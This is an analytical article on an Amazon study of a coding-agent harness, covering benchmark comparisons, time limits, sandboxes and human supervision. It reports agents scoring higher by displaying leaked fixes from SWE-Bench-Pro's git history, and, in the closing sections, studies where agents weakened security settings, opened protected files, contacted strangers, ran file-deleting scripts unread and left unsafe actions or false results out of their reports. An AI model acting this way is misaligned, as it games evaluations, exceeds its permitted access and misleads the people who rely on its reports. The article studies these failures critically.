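The revised paper contains another comparison with mini-SWE-agent, though it doesn't present it as one. For six of the 17 models on Deep-SWE, the published figure comes from DataCurve, the benchmark's maker, which ran mini-SWE-agent four times per task:

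| Model | SSA | mini-SWE-agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.51% | 67.0% | +7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.0 | 57.25% | 53.9% | +3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.28% | 59.0% | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.20% | 69.6% | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.84% | 69.9% | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.13% | 67.2% | −2.1 |

SSA scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with three models and lower with three, and its average lead was 1.6 points. Only the GPT-5.5 result counts as exceeding the published score. DataCurve's figures use each model's best reasoning-effort setting, which slightly favors mini-SWE-agent, but they show little sign of a consistent advantage for SSA.

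Mini-SWE-agent is also much simpler. It gives the model a shell and no separate editing tool, so it has none of SSA's rules for ambiguous edits. If those rules mattered much to the final score, SSA should score clearly higher with the Claude models, which normally use SSA's string-replacement editor. Its average lead with the three Claude models in the table is 1.5 points. Strong models may rarely send ambiguous edits, or they may notice and repair the damage, but the scores don't show which.

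### From the scores to the intent-execution gap

Amazon Science says the research shows that narrowing the gap is enough for state-of-the-art results "without any task-specific tuning." The scores support this only if SSA has a smaller gap than other harnesses and the smaller gap is the reason for its results. The scientists did not measure the gap in SSA or in the developers' harnesses. Two harnesses could get the same score because both carry out edits faithfully, or because one makes more mistakes but has a better prompt.

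SSA also differs from other harnesses in its prompts, tools, limits on conversation length, reasoning settings and servers, any of which could change a score. Only the tools have much to do with whether the harness carries out what the model intended.

The Deep-SWE prompt, for example, tells the agent to run the project's whole test suite before changing anything, record which tests fail, and finish with no more failures than it started with. Careful programmers work this way in any project, but Gupta and colleagues explain that they added the step because Deep-SWE gives zero to a repair that breaks a test that used to pass. If this step raised SSA's scores, the gain came from better instructions and had nothing to do with the gap.

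An ablation, in which researchers remove one feature at a time and measure how much the score falls, would help settle the matter. For example, they could let SSA apply the first match when an edit is ambiguous, or replace its diffs with a short success message. The paper reports no such test. Running one model on all of SWE-Bench-Verified with a single feature removed would have taken 2,500 runs, less than 2% of the number in the study.

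The repair of gpt-oss-120b's faulty tool calls suggests why an ablation might give modest results. The repair produced a large gain but left SSA only 2.6 points above OpenAI's published score. Two harnesses without serious faults may perform almost equally well, even though a serious fault can ruin a good model's results. The near-zero average difference on SWE-Bench-Verified is consistent with this.

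### Fixes left in SWE-Bench-Pro's containers

The SWE-Bench-Pro scores have a separate problem. Each task is based on a bug that a real project's programmers later fixed, and the container gives the agent the project's files as they were before the fix. The container also holds the project's git history, a record of its saved versions, or commits. In the public containers, this history can include later commits, one of which may be the fix.

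An agent can find it without breaking any rule. Programmers often read a project's history to learn why a piece of code exists, and the command `git log -p` prints past changes line by line. If the agent comes across the identifier of a later commit, it can display that commit with `git show`. The benchmark's designers intended the containers to include history only up to the starting version.

Gupta and colleagues made cleaned copies of the containers. They kept the project's files exactly as they were but deleted the links to outside copies of the project and every branch and tag, then created a single new branch at the starting version. They reran 17 of the 21 original models. The first 13 are in this table, which also gives the share of tasks on which a successful run had used `git show` to display the exact fix:

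| Model | Public containers | Cleaned containers | Tasks with the fix displayed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 4.67% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 4.32% | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 5.33% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 58.57% | 57.45% | 0% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.65% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 0% | 56.0% |
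| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.37% | 45.82% | 1.09% | None |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.57% | 51.02% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 53.87% | 53.51% | 0% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 44.26% | 44.10% | 0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% | 0.90% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | 0.21% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.43% | 50.04% | 0% | None |

Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points, or about 50 of the 731 tasks, when moved from the public containers to the cleaned ones. Its score went from 4 points above the one Anthropic published to almost 3 points below it. It also fell behind its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost more than 3 points each, while most of the other models changed by less than a point, which could be chance.

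The share of tasks with the fix displayed is a minimum, because it leaves out cases where the agent saw the same change through `git log -p`, in a merged branch or in a later commit that built on it. This may be why Opus 4.6 lost more points than its share of 4.67%. GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than its share of 5.33%, probably because it could have solved some of those tasks without help.

The other four models, all from the Qwen family, also ran in the public containers with an additional instruction that required the agent to read a file's history before editing it and to use `git log -S --all` to search for every function or other name mentioned in the bug report. The `--all` option extends the search to all branches, including those with later commits.

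| Model | Public containers | Public, told to read history | Cleaned containers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% | 49.5% |

With the instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored higher than any of the 21 original models did without it. The researchers don't report a run with the instruction in the cleaned containers, so some of the gain could come from legitimately reading older history. But they estimate that leaked fixes contributed to about 23% of this model's results and 28% of Qwen3-Coder Next's, so legitimate use of history probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

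Qwen3-Coder Next lost more than 14 points in the cleaned containers even though its original runs had no such instruction. In the public containers, it scored 13 points above the published score, SSA's biggest win on the benchmark, but in the cleaned containers it scored about a point below. The model had evidently found many of the fixes on its own, and a better harness does not plausibly explain the original lead.

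### Whether the leak explains the shortfalls

Four of SSA's five shortfalls are on SWE-Bench-Pro, for GPT-5.2-codex, Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and Qwen3.5 27B. The leak doesn't explain them in any simple way, because it can only have helped SSA. All four models remain short in the cleaned containers, where the first three scored even lower and Qwen3.5 27B gained only 0.24 points.

The leak could explain the shortfalls if the developers' own agents used it more than SSA's did. This is possible for the Qwen models, because an instruction to read the history lifted two of the three above their published scores and brought the third within SSA's margin of error. But there is no evidence that Alibaba used such an instruction. For GPT-5.2-codex, SSA's runs never displayed the exact fix, and it isn't known whether OpenAI's runs did.

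SSA also loses about 0.41 points with every model because three of the 731 tasks always fail on Amazon's servers. Adding those points back would still leave the four models short. Differences in prompts or settings could explain the shortfall, and so could chance, since correcting for repeated tasks brings three of the four within the interval.

SSA's overall record on SWE-Bench-Pro looks weaker with the cleaned scores. Eleven of the 17 rerun models have a published score. In the public containers, SSA exceeded the published score for five models, matched it for two and fell short for four. In the cleaned containers, with the same kind of intervals, SSA exceeded it for one, matched it for five and fell short for five.

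This isn't a fair comparison either, because the developers may have used the public containers. Gupta and colleagues consider the cleaned scores a better estimate of a model's ability, and recommend that others use them or report how much of the leak their agents saw. Yet their total of 61 out of 66 uses scores from the public containers. They give no cleaned scores for the newer models on this benchmark, such as Opus 5.0 (79.53%) and Fable 5 (79.12%), so the leak's effect on those scores is unknown.

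### Other measurements of harness effects

Evidence from outside Amazon supports the claim that the harness affects scores, although the size of the effect varies. A 2026 survey found a median gap of 13.6% between the same model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. This gap tends to grow as researchers add more harnesses, and it gives little idea of what a company would gain by switching from one good harness to another.

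Future AGI, which sells AI evaluation software, collected results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench-Pro. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, got 45.89% with SWE-agent. Augment Code, which makes coding tools, got between 49.75% and 51.80% with three commercial harnesses (Claude Code, Cursor and its own Auggie). SSA's score for the same model was 54.58%, or 53.70% in the cleaned containers.

These scores span almost 9 points, but three organizations produced them, and their servers, settings and containers may have differed. The three harnesses that Augment Code tested itself were only about 2 points apart. This again suggests that competent harnesses perform similarly, though Augment Code had a commercial interest in the result.

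Two of the studies described earlier changed fewer things at once. o1 gained far more from a tool-call format it supported directly than other agents lost when they had to use string replacement. Both are harness effects, but being unable to use its tools properly hurts a model far more than having a slightly less convenient editor.

Changing the harness can also distort comparisons between models. According to Future AGI, Scale AI now tests newer models with mini-SWE-agent, so a new model's lead over an old one on the same leaderboard may come partly from the change of harness. SSA avoids much of this problem by keeping its main loop the same for every model, which may be a better reason to use it than its average lead of a point or two.

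### Whether performance depends on one provider

Deoras has claimed that good agent performance is not locked into one provider. This could mean that several companies' models do well in the same harness, or that a customer can switch between them without losing performance. The study offers better evidence for the first interpretation than for the second.

On Deep-SWE, the best models from six developers finished within about 5 points of one another:

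| Model | SSA's score on Deep-SWE |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 77.00% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.10% |
| Grok 4.7 | 72.39% |

The main exception is Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, at 44.77%. These results came after Fortune interviewed Deoras in June, when the available results were less even. On Terminal-Bench-2 without time and memory limits, Opus 4.6 solved 83.14% of the tasks, GPT-5.3 80.67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.00%, but Grok 4.2 and the best Qwen model each solved only about 56%. At that point a customer could choose among only three of the five developers for this kind of work.

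Gupta and colleagues are more cautious than Deoras. They write that their full tables are meant for comparing each model with its developer's own figures, not for comparing model families.

The evidence on switching models is weaker because SSA changes some of its prompts and tools along with the model. Strands Agents' *Benchmark Harnesses*, the project's web page, calls the software "model-agnostic" and lists adapters for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. Amazon Science says that effective agent design "is not entirely model agnostic." Both can be true, since a program may accept any model but need different settings to get the best from each. To measure the performance lost by switching, the scientists would have to run a model with the settings made for another family, and they report no such test. A company with its own prompts and tools might lose more performance than SSA did,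 or have to spend time adapting them.

AWS has a commercial interest in this claim. Its Bedrock service, which the study used to run all its Claude and GPT-6 models, sells access to models from many developers. If customers regard models as interchangeable, they have more reason to choose a platform that offers many of them over a single developer's service. That doesn't make the claim wrong, and SSA also works with developers' own services, so using it doesn't tie a customer to AWS. But none of the 38 models is from Nova, Amazon's own family, so the study can't show whether a customer could switch to Amazon's models as easily as to others.

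## How time limits and server capacity change scores

SSA's largest average lead over published scores was 2.9 points, on Terminal-Bench-2. That benchmark limits the time and computing resources for each task, so an agent that would have found the answer still fails if its time runs out first. Some of that time can go to delays unrelated to the agent's ability. Benchmaxing raises the score of an unchanged agent by using faster servers or a longer time limit.

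### How delays use up an agent's time

Gupta and colleagues identified two main sources of delay from their logs. The first is the limit on how many requests and tokens a model's servers can handle per minute. If an evaluation runs too many tasks at once, replies slow down or fail, and the harness has to resend its requests. The second is the internet connection, which tasks on the same machine share. Nearly every task requires the agent to download software, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch, and sharing slows each download.

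Suppose a task has a limit of 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. The agent has to download 2 gigabytes of software, wait for 50 replies from the model and run commands for 200 seconds. These invented numbers show how a delay can decide the result:

| Seconds spent on | Normal conditions | Four tasks share the connection | Slow model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 80 | 320 | 80 |
| Model replies | 400 | 400 | 650 |
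| Commands | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 920 | 930 |

The model writes the same text in all three cases, but it finishes in time only under normal conditions. The SWE-Bench benchmarks have no such time limit, so a slow server would mostly make the evaluation take longer.

Command batching, which could save time, helped only some model families. The Amazon scientists ran at most ten tasks at once to keep the system stable.

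The downloads create another risk, because an agent with internet access could look up a published solution, much as some agents found fixes in SWE-Bench-Pro's git history. Amazon Science reports that a manual review of the trajectories found no attempts to copy solutions.

### Scores with and without the limits

For the 13 closed models, the constrained score comes from runs with the benchmark's limits, and the unconstrained score comes from runs without the limits on memory and the agent's time. Gupta and colleagues regard the unconstrained score as an upper bound on what an agent can achieve.

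| Model | Constrained | Unconstrained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.69% | 74.60% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.71% | 74.15% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.93% | 83.14% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.39% | 72.35% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.58% | 79.10% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.05% | 80.67% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.21% | 54.83% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.76% | 73.70% | 4.9 |
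| Grok 4.2 | 52.35% | 56.40% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.13% | 76.00% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.59% | 66.29% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.57% | 43.37% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.80% | 42.47% | 0.7 |

The average gain is 5.6 points. The paper describes the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points across models, but only six of the 13 fall in that range. Six gained less and GPT-5.2 gained more.

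The smallest gains could be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging five runs reduces this variation, but Terminal-Bench-2 has fewer than a fifth as many tasks as SWE-Bench-Verified, which increases it. Still, all 13 models improved, which would happen only about once in 8,000 times if the limits had no effect.

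Removing the limits can also change which of two models scores higher. GPT-5.2 scored 6.1 points below GPT-5.2-codex with the limits and 0.9 points above it without them. The two weakest models gained the least, probably because more time doesn't help an agent that can't solve the task anyway.

Eleven of these models have published scores, which their developers obtained with the limits in place. SSA's constrained scores exceeded four of those and matched seven, while its unconstrained scores would have exceeded eight and matched three. Gupta and colleagues compared constrained scores with each other and used unconstrained ones only for the Qwen models, whose developer had also tested without the limits.

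### Five tasks that often run out of time

According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but were reliably solved without them:

- `make-doom-for-mips`, which involves building the video game Doom for a different type of processor
- `torch-pipeline-parallelism`, which involves splitting the training of a model into stages with PyTorch
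- `gpt2-codegolf`, which involves writing a very short program that runs the language model GPT-2
- `caffe-cifar-10`, which involves training an image classifier with an old machine-learning library
- `train-fasttext`, which involves training a text classifier

Each task is worth 1.12 points, so these five can add at most 5.6 points to a score. That could account for the whole gain for eight of the 13 models, but most of GPT-5.2's gain came from other tasks.

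The scientists removed the time and memory limits together, so their scores don't show which limit caused the failures. Timeouts suggest the time limit, but a memory shortage can also slow a program down or crash it, and the agent then needs more time to recover.

### No separate test of server capacity

The paper's main text makes the broader claim that server throughput, the number of tasks on one machine, command batching and the benchmark's own limits each move the score by 5 to 10 points, and it cites an appendix for the analysis. The appendix gives a figure only for removing the limits. It describes how slow servers and shared connections cause timeouts, but includes no runs that compare a fast server with a slow one, or one task per machine with several. It describes the effect of batching as mixed.

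The revised paper therefore agrees with what Lichtenberg wrote in June, but it doesn't add the measurements that would support it.

In Amazon's own runs, these factors probably had a smaller effect. Delays lower scores mainly by making agents run out of time, so removing the time limit should undo most of the damage. The average gain of 5.6 points from removing it therefore combines the effects of slow servers, shared connections, a lack of memory and limits that were too tight, so each factor can't have lowered the average model's score by 5 to 10 points. A single factor could lower a badly configured system's score that much, but the paper doesn't report a test of such a system.

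*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related measurement. The Chinese AI company Z.ai repaired the software environments of all 89 tasks so that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would run properly in them. The repairs included installing a utility whose absence had made the agent crash. These repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The 5.5-point gain supports the general idea that the set-up affects scores, though it came from fixing the environments and not from faster servers.

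### An audit of the benchmark

Buchanan and colleagues at Stanford and Cornell wanted to know how many of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks were faulty. The benchmark's makers had reviewed every task before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports.

The researchers used AI agents for much of the checking. One agent collected the task files, records of earlier runs and user reports. Another looked for defects and proposed a repair. A third challenged the finding and ran the reference solution, a known correct answer that should always pass. The benchmark's maintainers then decided which repairs to accept.

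The audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one kind of defect:

| Defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagreed | 16 |
| Outside software or web content had changed since release | 12 |
| The container or its resources were inadequate | 8 |

In one task, an agent could follow every instruction and still fail, because the tests required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical and the instructions didn't mention this.

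The AI workflow flagged about 20 of the 28 tasks that were eventually repaired, along with about 15 that the maintainers left unchanged, which shows why they had to review its findings. This comparison isn't an independent test of the workflow's accuracy, because the workflow helped produce the list of repaired tasks. Some of the defects were already known, including 11 that Z.ai had found.

The maintainers released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1 in May 2026. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The ranking hardly changed overall (the correlation between the two orders was 0.958, where 1 means identical), but some agents moved by up to three places. The old version could therefore tell strong agents from weak ones but was unreliable for close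 comparisons.

Repairs didn't always raise scores. In one task, a broken container had left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong solutions. The task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. The two weakest agents also scored slightly lower on the new version, since most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them even after the repairs.

All five of Amazon's timeout-prone tasks are among the 28. This table gives their pass rates across the agents in the audit:

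| Task | What the repair changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Instructions, container, tests, time, memory, processors | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `gpt2-codegolf` | Memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| `torch-pipeline-parallelism` | Memory | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| `make-doom-for-mips` | Reference solution | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| `train-fasttext` | Tests | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Only `caffe-cifar-10` received more time, and it was the only task that agents then solved often. More memory made little difference to two of the others. These results and Amazon's finding that agents solve these tasks without the limits suggest that time was the main obstacle, although `caffe-cifar-10` received several other repairs.

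The audit's rule for setting time limits helps explain why four tasks stayed so hard. When the researchers raised a limit, they aimed for at least 1.5 times the time the reference solution and the tests needed. But a reference solution already contains the answer, while an agent also needs time to explore, wait for the model and correct its mistakes.

### Harness gaps that shrank with more time

The audit also tested whether time limits exaggerate the differences between harnesses. The researchers ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. They used the normal limits and then allowed up to 32 times as long.

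With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With more time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. In an earlier summary of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re gave the largest gap as 29.9 points and reported that a larger budget closed it. The more precise November 2026 version shows that a small gap remained for GPT-5.4 mini.

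Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. This weakens Amazon's finding that SSA does better than Terminus-2, because some of SSA's lead may come from finishing in time. The scientists could check this by running Terminus-2 without the limits, but they don't report doing so.

The result also shows that the difference of 5 to 10 points isn't fixed by the benchmark, since slower harnesses can gain more from extra time. With GPT-5.4, SSA gained 6.5 points when Amazon removed the limits. Terminus-2 gained about 20 points more than Codex from the longer limit.

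A timeout doesn't prove that an agent would have succeeded with more time. In the audit, more than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. Many of those agents were probably stuck. When the researchers extended the limits, timeouts nearly disappeared for most models, but many tasks remained unsolved. Also, 11.8% of the runs that timed out still passed, because the agent had already left a working solution in the files.

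### Whether a time limit is a fair condition

Deoras told Fortune that current benchmarks are "extremely fragile" and argued that gains from loosening time or server limits aren't real, because agents in production have to work within limits too. A company that needs a repair within ten minutes gets little from an agent that takes three hours. A score measured under limits is more useful to that company, provided its own servers and limits resemble those in the test.

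Terminal-Bench has since given every task eight hours in version 4.0, and its maintainers report that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. The maintainers first ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that wouldn't affect the scores. This removes most of the problem that Amazon described, but a slow agent can now score as well as a fast one, so speed and cost need separate figures. On version 4.0, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5.

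Frequent revisions to the benchmark make it harder to track progress over time. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), which introduced version 2.0, reported scores below 65% for the best agents. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the version 2.1 leaderboard with 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Better models probably explain most of the rise, but repairs to the benchmark must explain some of it.

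### A leaderboard entry with altered time limits

At least one agent is known to have reached a leaderboard with the wrong time limits. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, had used altered limits on the benchmark's first version. They asked the company to rerun the test. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 again had the highest score with the correct limits.

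In a later notice, Terminal-Bench listed the case as cheating, which it defines as altering the benchmark in a way that gives an agent an advantage. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that changing the limits was against the rules. The case shows that benchmaxing happens and that it can be hard to distinguish from a mistake. It only weakly supports Fortune's statement that the industry routinely manipulates or ignores these conditions.

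Slow servers are harder to regulate than altered time limits. A developer with plenty of server capacity can follow every rule and still score higher than an outsider who tests the same model over a busy public service. The outsider's lower score then looks like a failure to reproduce the result.

### KiroRank

KiroRank ranked Amazon employees by how much they used Kiro, the company's AI development environment. Fortune compared the leaderboard with benchmaxing. On 12 May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts, which people in the industry call "tokenmaxxing."

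Amazon closed the leaderboard later that month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI," according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that he called the leaderboard well intentioned but said the inflated use had cost Amazon money. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times.

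Amazon told Fortune that KiroRank was a test version that only some employees had used. The company said it tracks tokens to understand costs and efficiency, and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity. But in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, an employee describes deliberately climbing the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. If this is accurate, at least one manager treated AI use as a sign of good work, whatever the company's policy.

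### Goodhart's law and the two kinds of gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, explains why such measures fail. A measure is useful when it rises and falls with the thing people care about. Developers who use an AI tool for real work also use more tokens, so token counts can give a rough idea of how widely a company has adopted the tool. Once a high count brings status or a better review, employees have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it. An agent working on a pointless task overnight uses as many tokens as one doing something useful, so the count becomes a poor measure of the work.

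A higher benchmark score normally means a better model or harness. But a developer who mainly wants a higher score can also get one by adding server capacity or relaxing a time limit, which may be much easier than improving the agent.

Deoras still had good reason to distinguish the two practices. Tokenmaxxing uses tokens on tasks that may not need doing, so the company pays for work of little or no value. In benchmaxing, the agent does solve the extra tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 83% of Terminal-Bench-2 without the limits, which is accurate for those conditions. The score is misleading only if someone presents it as the result under the normal limits or compares it with another model's score under those limits.

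The two also differ in intent. People give agents pointless tasks on purpose, but a research group can change a score by several points without knowing it, through its choice of server. Goodhart's law explains why someone would deliberately choose favorable conditions, but not the accidental differences, which would exist even if no one cared about the ranking and which make up most of what the Amazon scientists describe.

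Lichtenberg writes that the law applied twice within the same company. That fits KiroRank, but the research doesn't show Amazon benchmaxing.

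## Sandboxes and human supervision in real use

When an agent runs a bad command in a benchmark, it loses a fraction of a point and the researchers discard its container. On a company's live systems, the same command could delete customer records or interrupt a service. Deoras told Fortune that companies may be flying blind with agents on live systems, and he proposed sandboxes as the remedy.

### Deoras's case for sandboxes

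According to Lichtenberg, Deoras argues that agents need somewhere to test their guesses. An agent that can test them only on the live system will either be too cautious or take actions that Deoras considers very risky in the long term. Software teams have long solved a similar problem by trying changes in development environments and running tests before any customer sees them, and Deoras wants agents to be able to do the same.

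The agent whose script changed thousands of the online shop's customer records without fixing the refund emails could have first run the script on a copy of the shop's software and database. It could then have produced a test email, seen that the currency was still wrong, discarded the copy and looked for another cause. Without a copy, a cautious agent might have refused to run the script, which would have protected the records but left the emails wrong.

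The sandbox limits the damage whatever the agent does, but it provides evidence of whether a repair works only if the agent looks for it. If an agent runs its script in the sandbox, sees no error message and never produces a test email, it will recommend the wrong repair for release.

The copy can also differ from the live system. If the shop's test database contains fifty invented customers who all pay in dollars, the currency bug may never appear. The copy may also use a fake payment service and have no customers waiting for a page to load.

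A sandbox can't correct a misunderstood task either. Suppose the shop wants each refund email to show the customer's own currency, but the agent thinks every email should show dollars. The agent will write tests that check for dollars, and its repair will pass them.

Gupta and colleagues ran every agent in a container. To test whether sandboxes help, they would have needed a comparison group without sandboxes and a measure of harm, such as the number of records damaged. To test Deoras's other concern, they would also have had to count the tasks that agents abandoned out of caution. Their runs show that isolation alone doesn't make an agent's work correct. Gemini 3 Flash could run Django's code in its container without limit but still replaced a correct fix with a wrong one.

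### Who should supervise

When Fortune asked whether the harness is where a person steps in to correct an agent, Deoras answered "yes and no." He thinks the people in the loop should be the scientists who build agents, because they understand what goes wrong after release. He doesn't want to overwhelm users, who he thinks should direct the work and then "take the hands off."

One reason not to ask users to approve every step is that they eventually miss things, according to Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). A coding agent can make dozens of tool calls on one task, and a user who has approved forty harmless ones will probably not read the next one closely.

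But scientists who study failures afterwards can't stop a failure in progress, and they don't know what each user wanted. Only someone at the shop can say whether refund emails should show dollars. Deoras's division of labor therefore works better for errors that many users share, such as those caused by a faulty editing tool, than for a misunderstanding of one user's request.

It also leaves users heavily dependent on the agent's final report, since they no longer watch the steps that led to it.

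### What agents do after an ordinary error

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University tested how agents respond to ordinary errors when no attacker is involved. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data at a web address. Their container then simulated an error, for example by hiding the file or returning a "page not found" message. They call unsafe or harmful behavior after such an error an accidental meltdown.

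The May 2026 study covered eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four harnesses. Of 1,920 runs with simulated errors, 1,244 (64.8%, which the abstract gives as 64.7%) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity. The 13 types of behavior included searching through unrelated files, contacting strangers, weakening security settings and making false claims about the result. Language models labelled the behaviors. Experts checked 260 of them and agreed with 96.5% of the labels and 89.2% of the severity ratings.

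The type of error made a large difference. Adding up the study's counts for GPT-5 in all four harnesses gives these totals:

| Simulated error | Runs | Medium- and high-severity behaviors | Behaviors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File requires administrator rights | 72 | 210 | 292 |
| Permission denied | 72 | 151 | 210 |
| Website limits the number of requests | 72 | 141 | 196 |
| File not found | 72 | 132 | 183 |
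| Web page not found | 480 | 464 | 97 |
| Software library missing | 72 | 6 | 8 |
| Web page incomplete | 72 | 4 | 6 |

The wording of the requests probably explains the two low figures. In the library task, the user asked the agent to run a script and say whether a particular step had worked, so "no, a library is missing" was a complete answer. With the incomplete page, the agent could report what it had found and say the rest was missing. In the other tasks, an agent that stopped had little or nothing to deliver. This fits the earlier suggestion from research on nonexistent bugs that agents need to be told doing nothing is acceptable.

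The 64.8% figure therefore depends on the researchers' choice of errors. It also isn't a rate for everyday work, because all of these runs contained an error. Some of the behaviors are more serious than others. Many people would forgive an agent for searching too widely for a missing page, but not for opening a protected file.

### What the user hears about it

*Agent Meltdowns* states in its abstract that agents left the unsafe behavior out of their reports to the user in over half of the meltdowns. The results section gives a slightly better figure, with agents reporting 50.22% of medium- and high-severity behaviors. By either figure, a user who read only the final message would have missed about half of the unsafe behavior.

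Disclosure also depended on the harness. With GPT-5, agents disclosed 86.2% of these behaviors in OpenAI's Codex but only 54.3% in Magentic-One, an open-source harness. Yet Codex also accounted for 94 of GPT-5's 110 false or unsupported claims, so an agent can evidently be fairly open about its actions and still misstate the result.

In one run, an agent tried to get a data file but received a web page instead. It processed the page as data and reported the meaningless findings as a successful analysis, which the user had no obvious reason to doubt. The agent's mistake resembles the unchecked assumptions that worried Amazon's scientists.

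Most of the other meltdowns had a different cause. Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as normal runs, and among them, runs with meltdowns were longer on average than those without. Jha and colleagues suggest a link with overthinking, but step counts don't measure reasoning, and many of these agents were exploring their environment. Amazon's reasoning nudge prompts agents to use tools more, which wouldn't obviously help an agent that is already searching in places it shouldn't. Meltdowns occurred at all four reasoning effort levels tested with GPT-5, and higher effort didn't reduce them.

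Better models may not solve the problem. Five of the 13 behaviors became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, including broad web searches and attempts to get around access limits. A more capable model can find more ways to continue. The researchers had fewer runs for these models than for GPT-5, so they present the increase only as a sign of a trend.

The experiments also show the limits of a container. The agents' email tool was simulated, so strangers never received the messages agents tried to send them, but some agents could still reach the real internet. While looking for a file that didn't exist, one agent collected a researcher's public files and read them all into its context. The files included a well-known AI safety benchmark with requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's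 administration and campus security.

### Tasks an agent should have questioned

The requests in the Cornell study were reasonable, and problems began when the environment failed. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) instead studied tasks where the problem was the request itself or something the user had overlooked. They define blind goal-directedness as a bias toward pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

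The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. They tested nine models and used a language model to judge whether each agent had shown the bias and whether it had fully carried out the unwanted action:

| Problem with the task | Example | Showed the bias | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm appears only in context | Post the contents of a text file, which turns out to contain a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
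| Important details are missing | Run a script that tidies a folder, when the folder contains two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

In the second example, agents often chose a script by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. This is very close to the failure Amazon's scientists describe. A sandbox would help, because running the script on a copy of the folder first would have shown the agent an empty folder.

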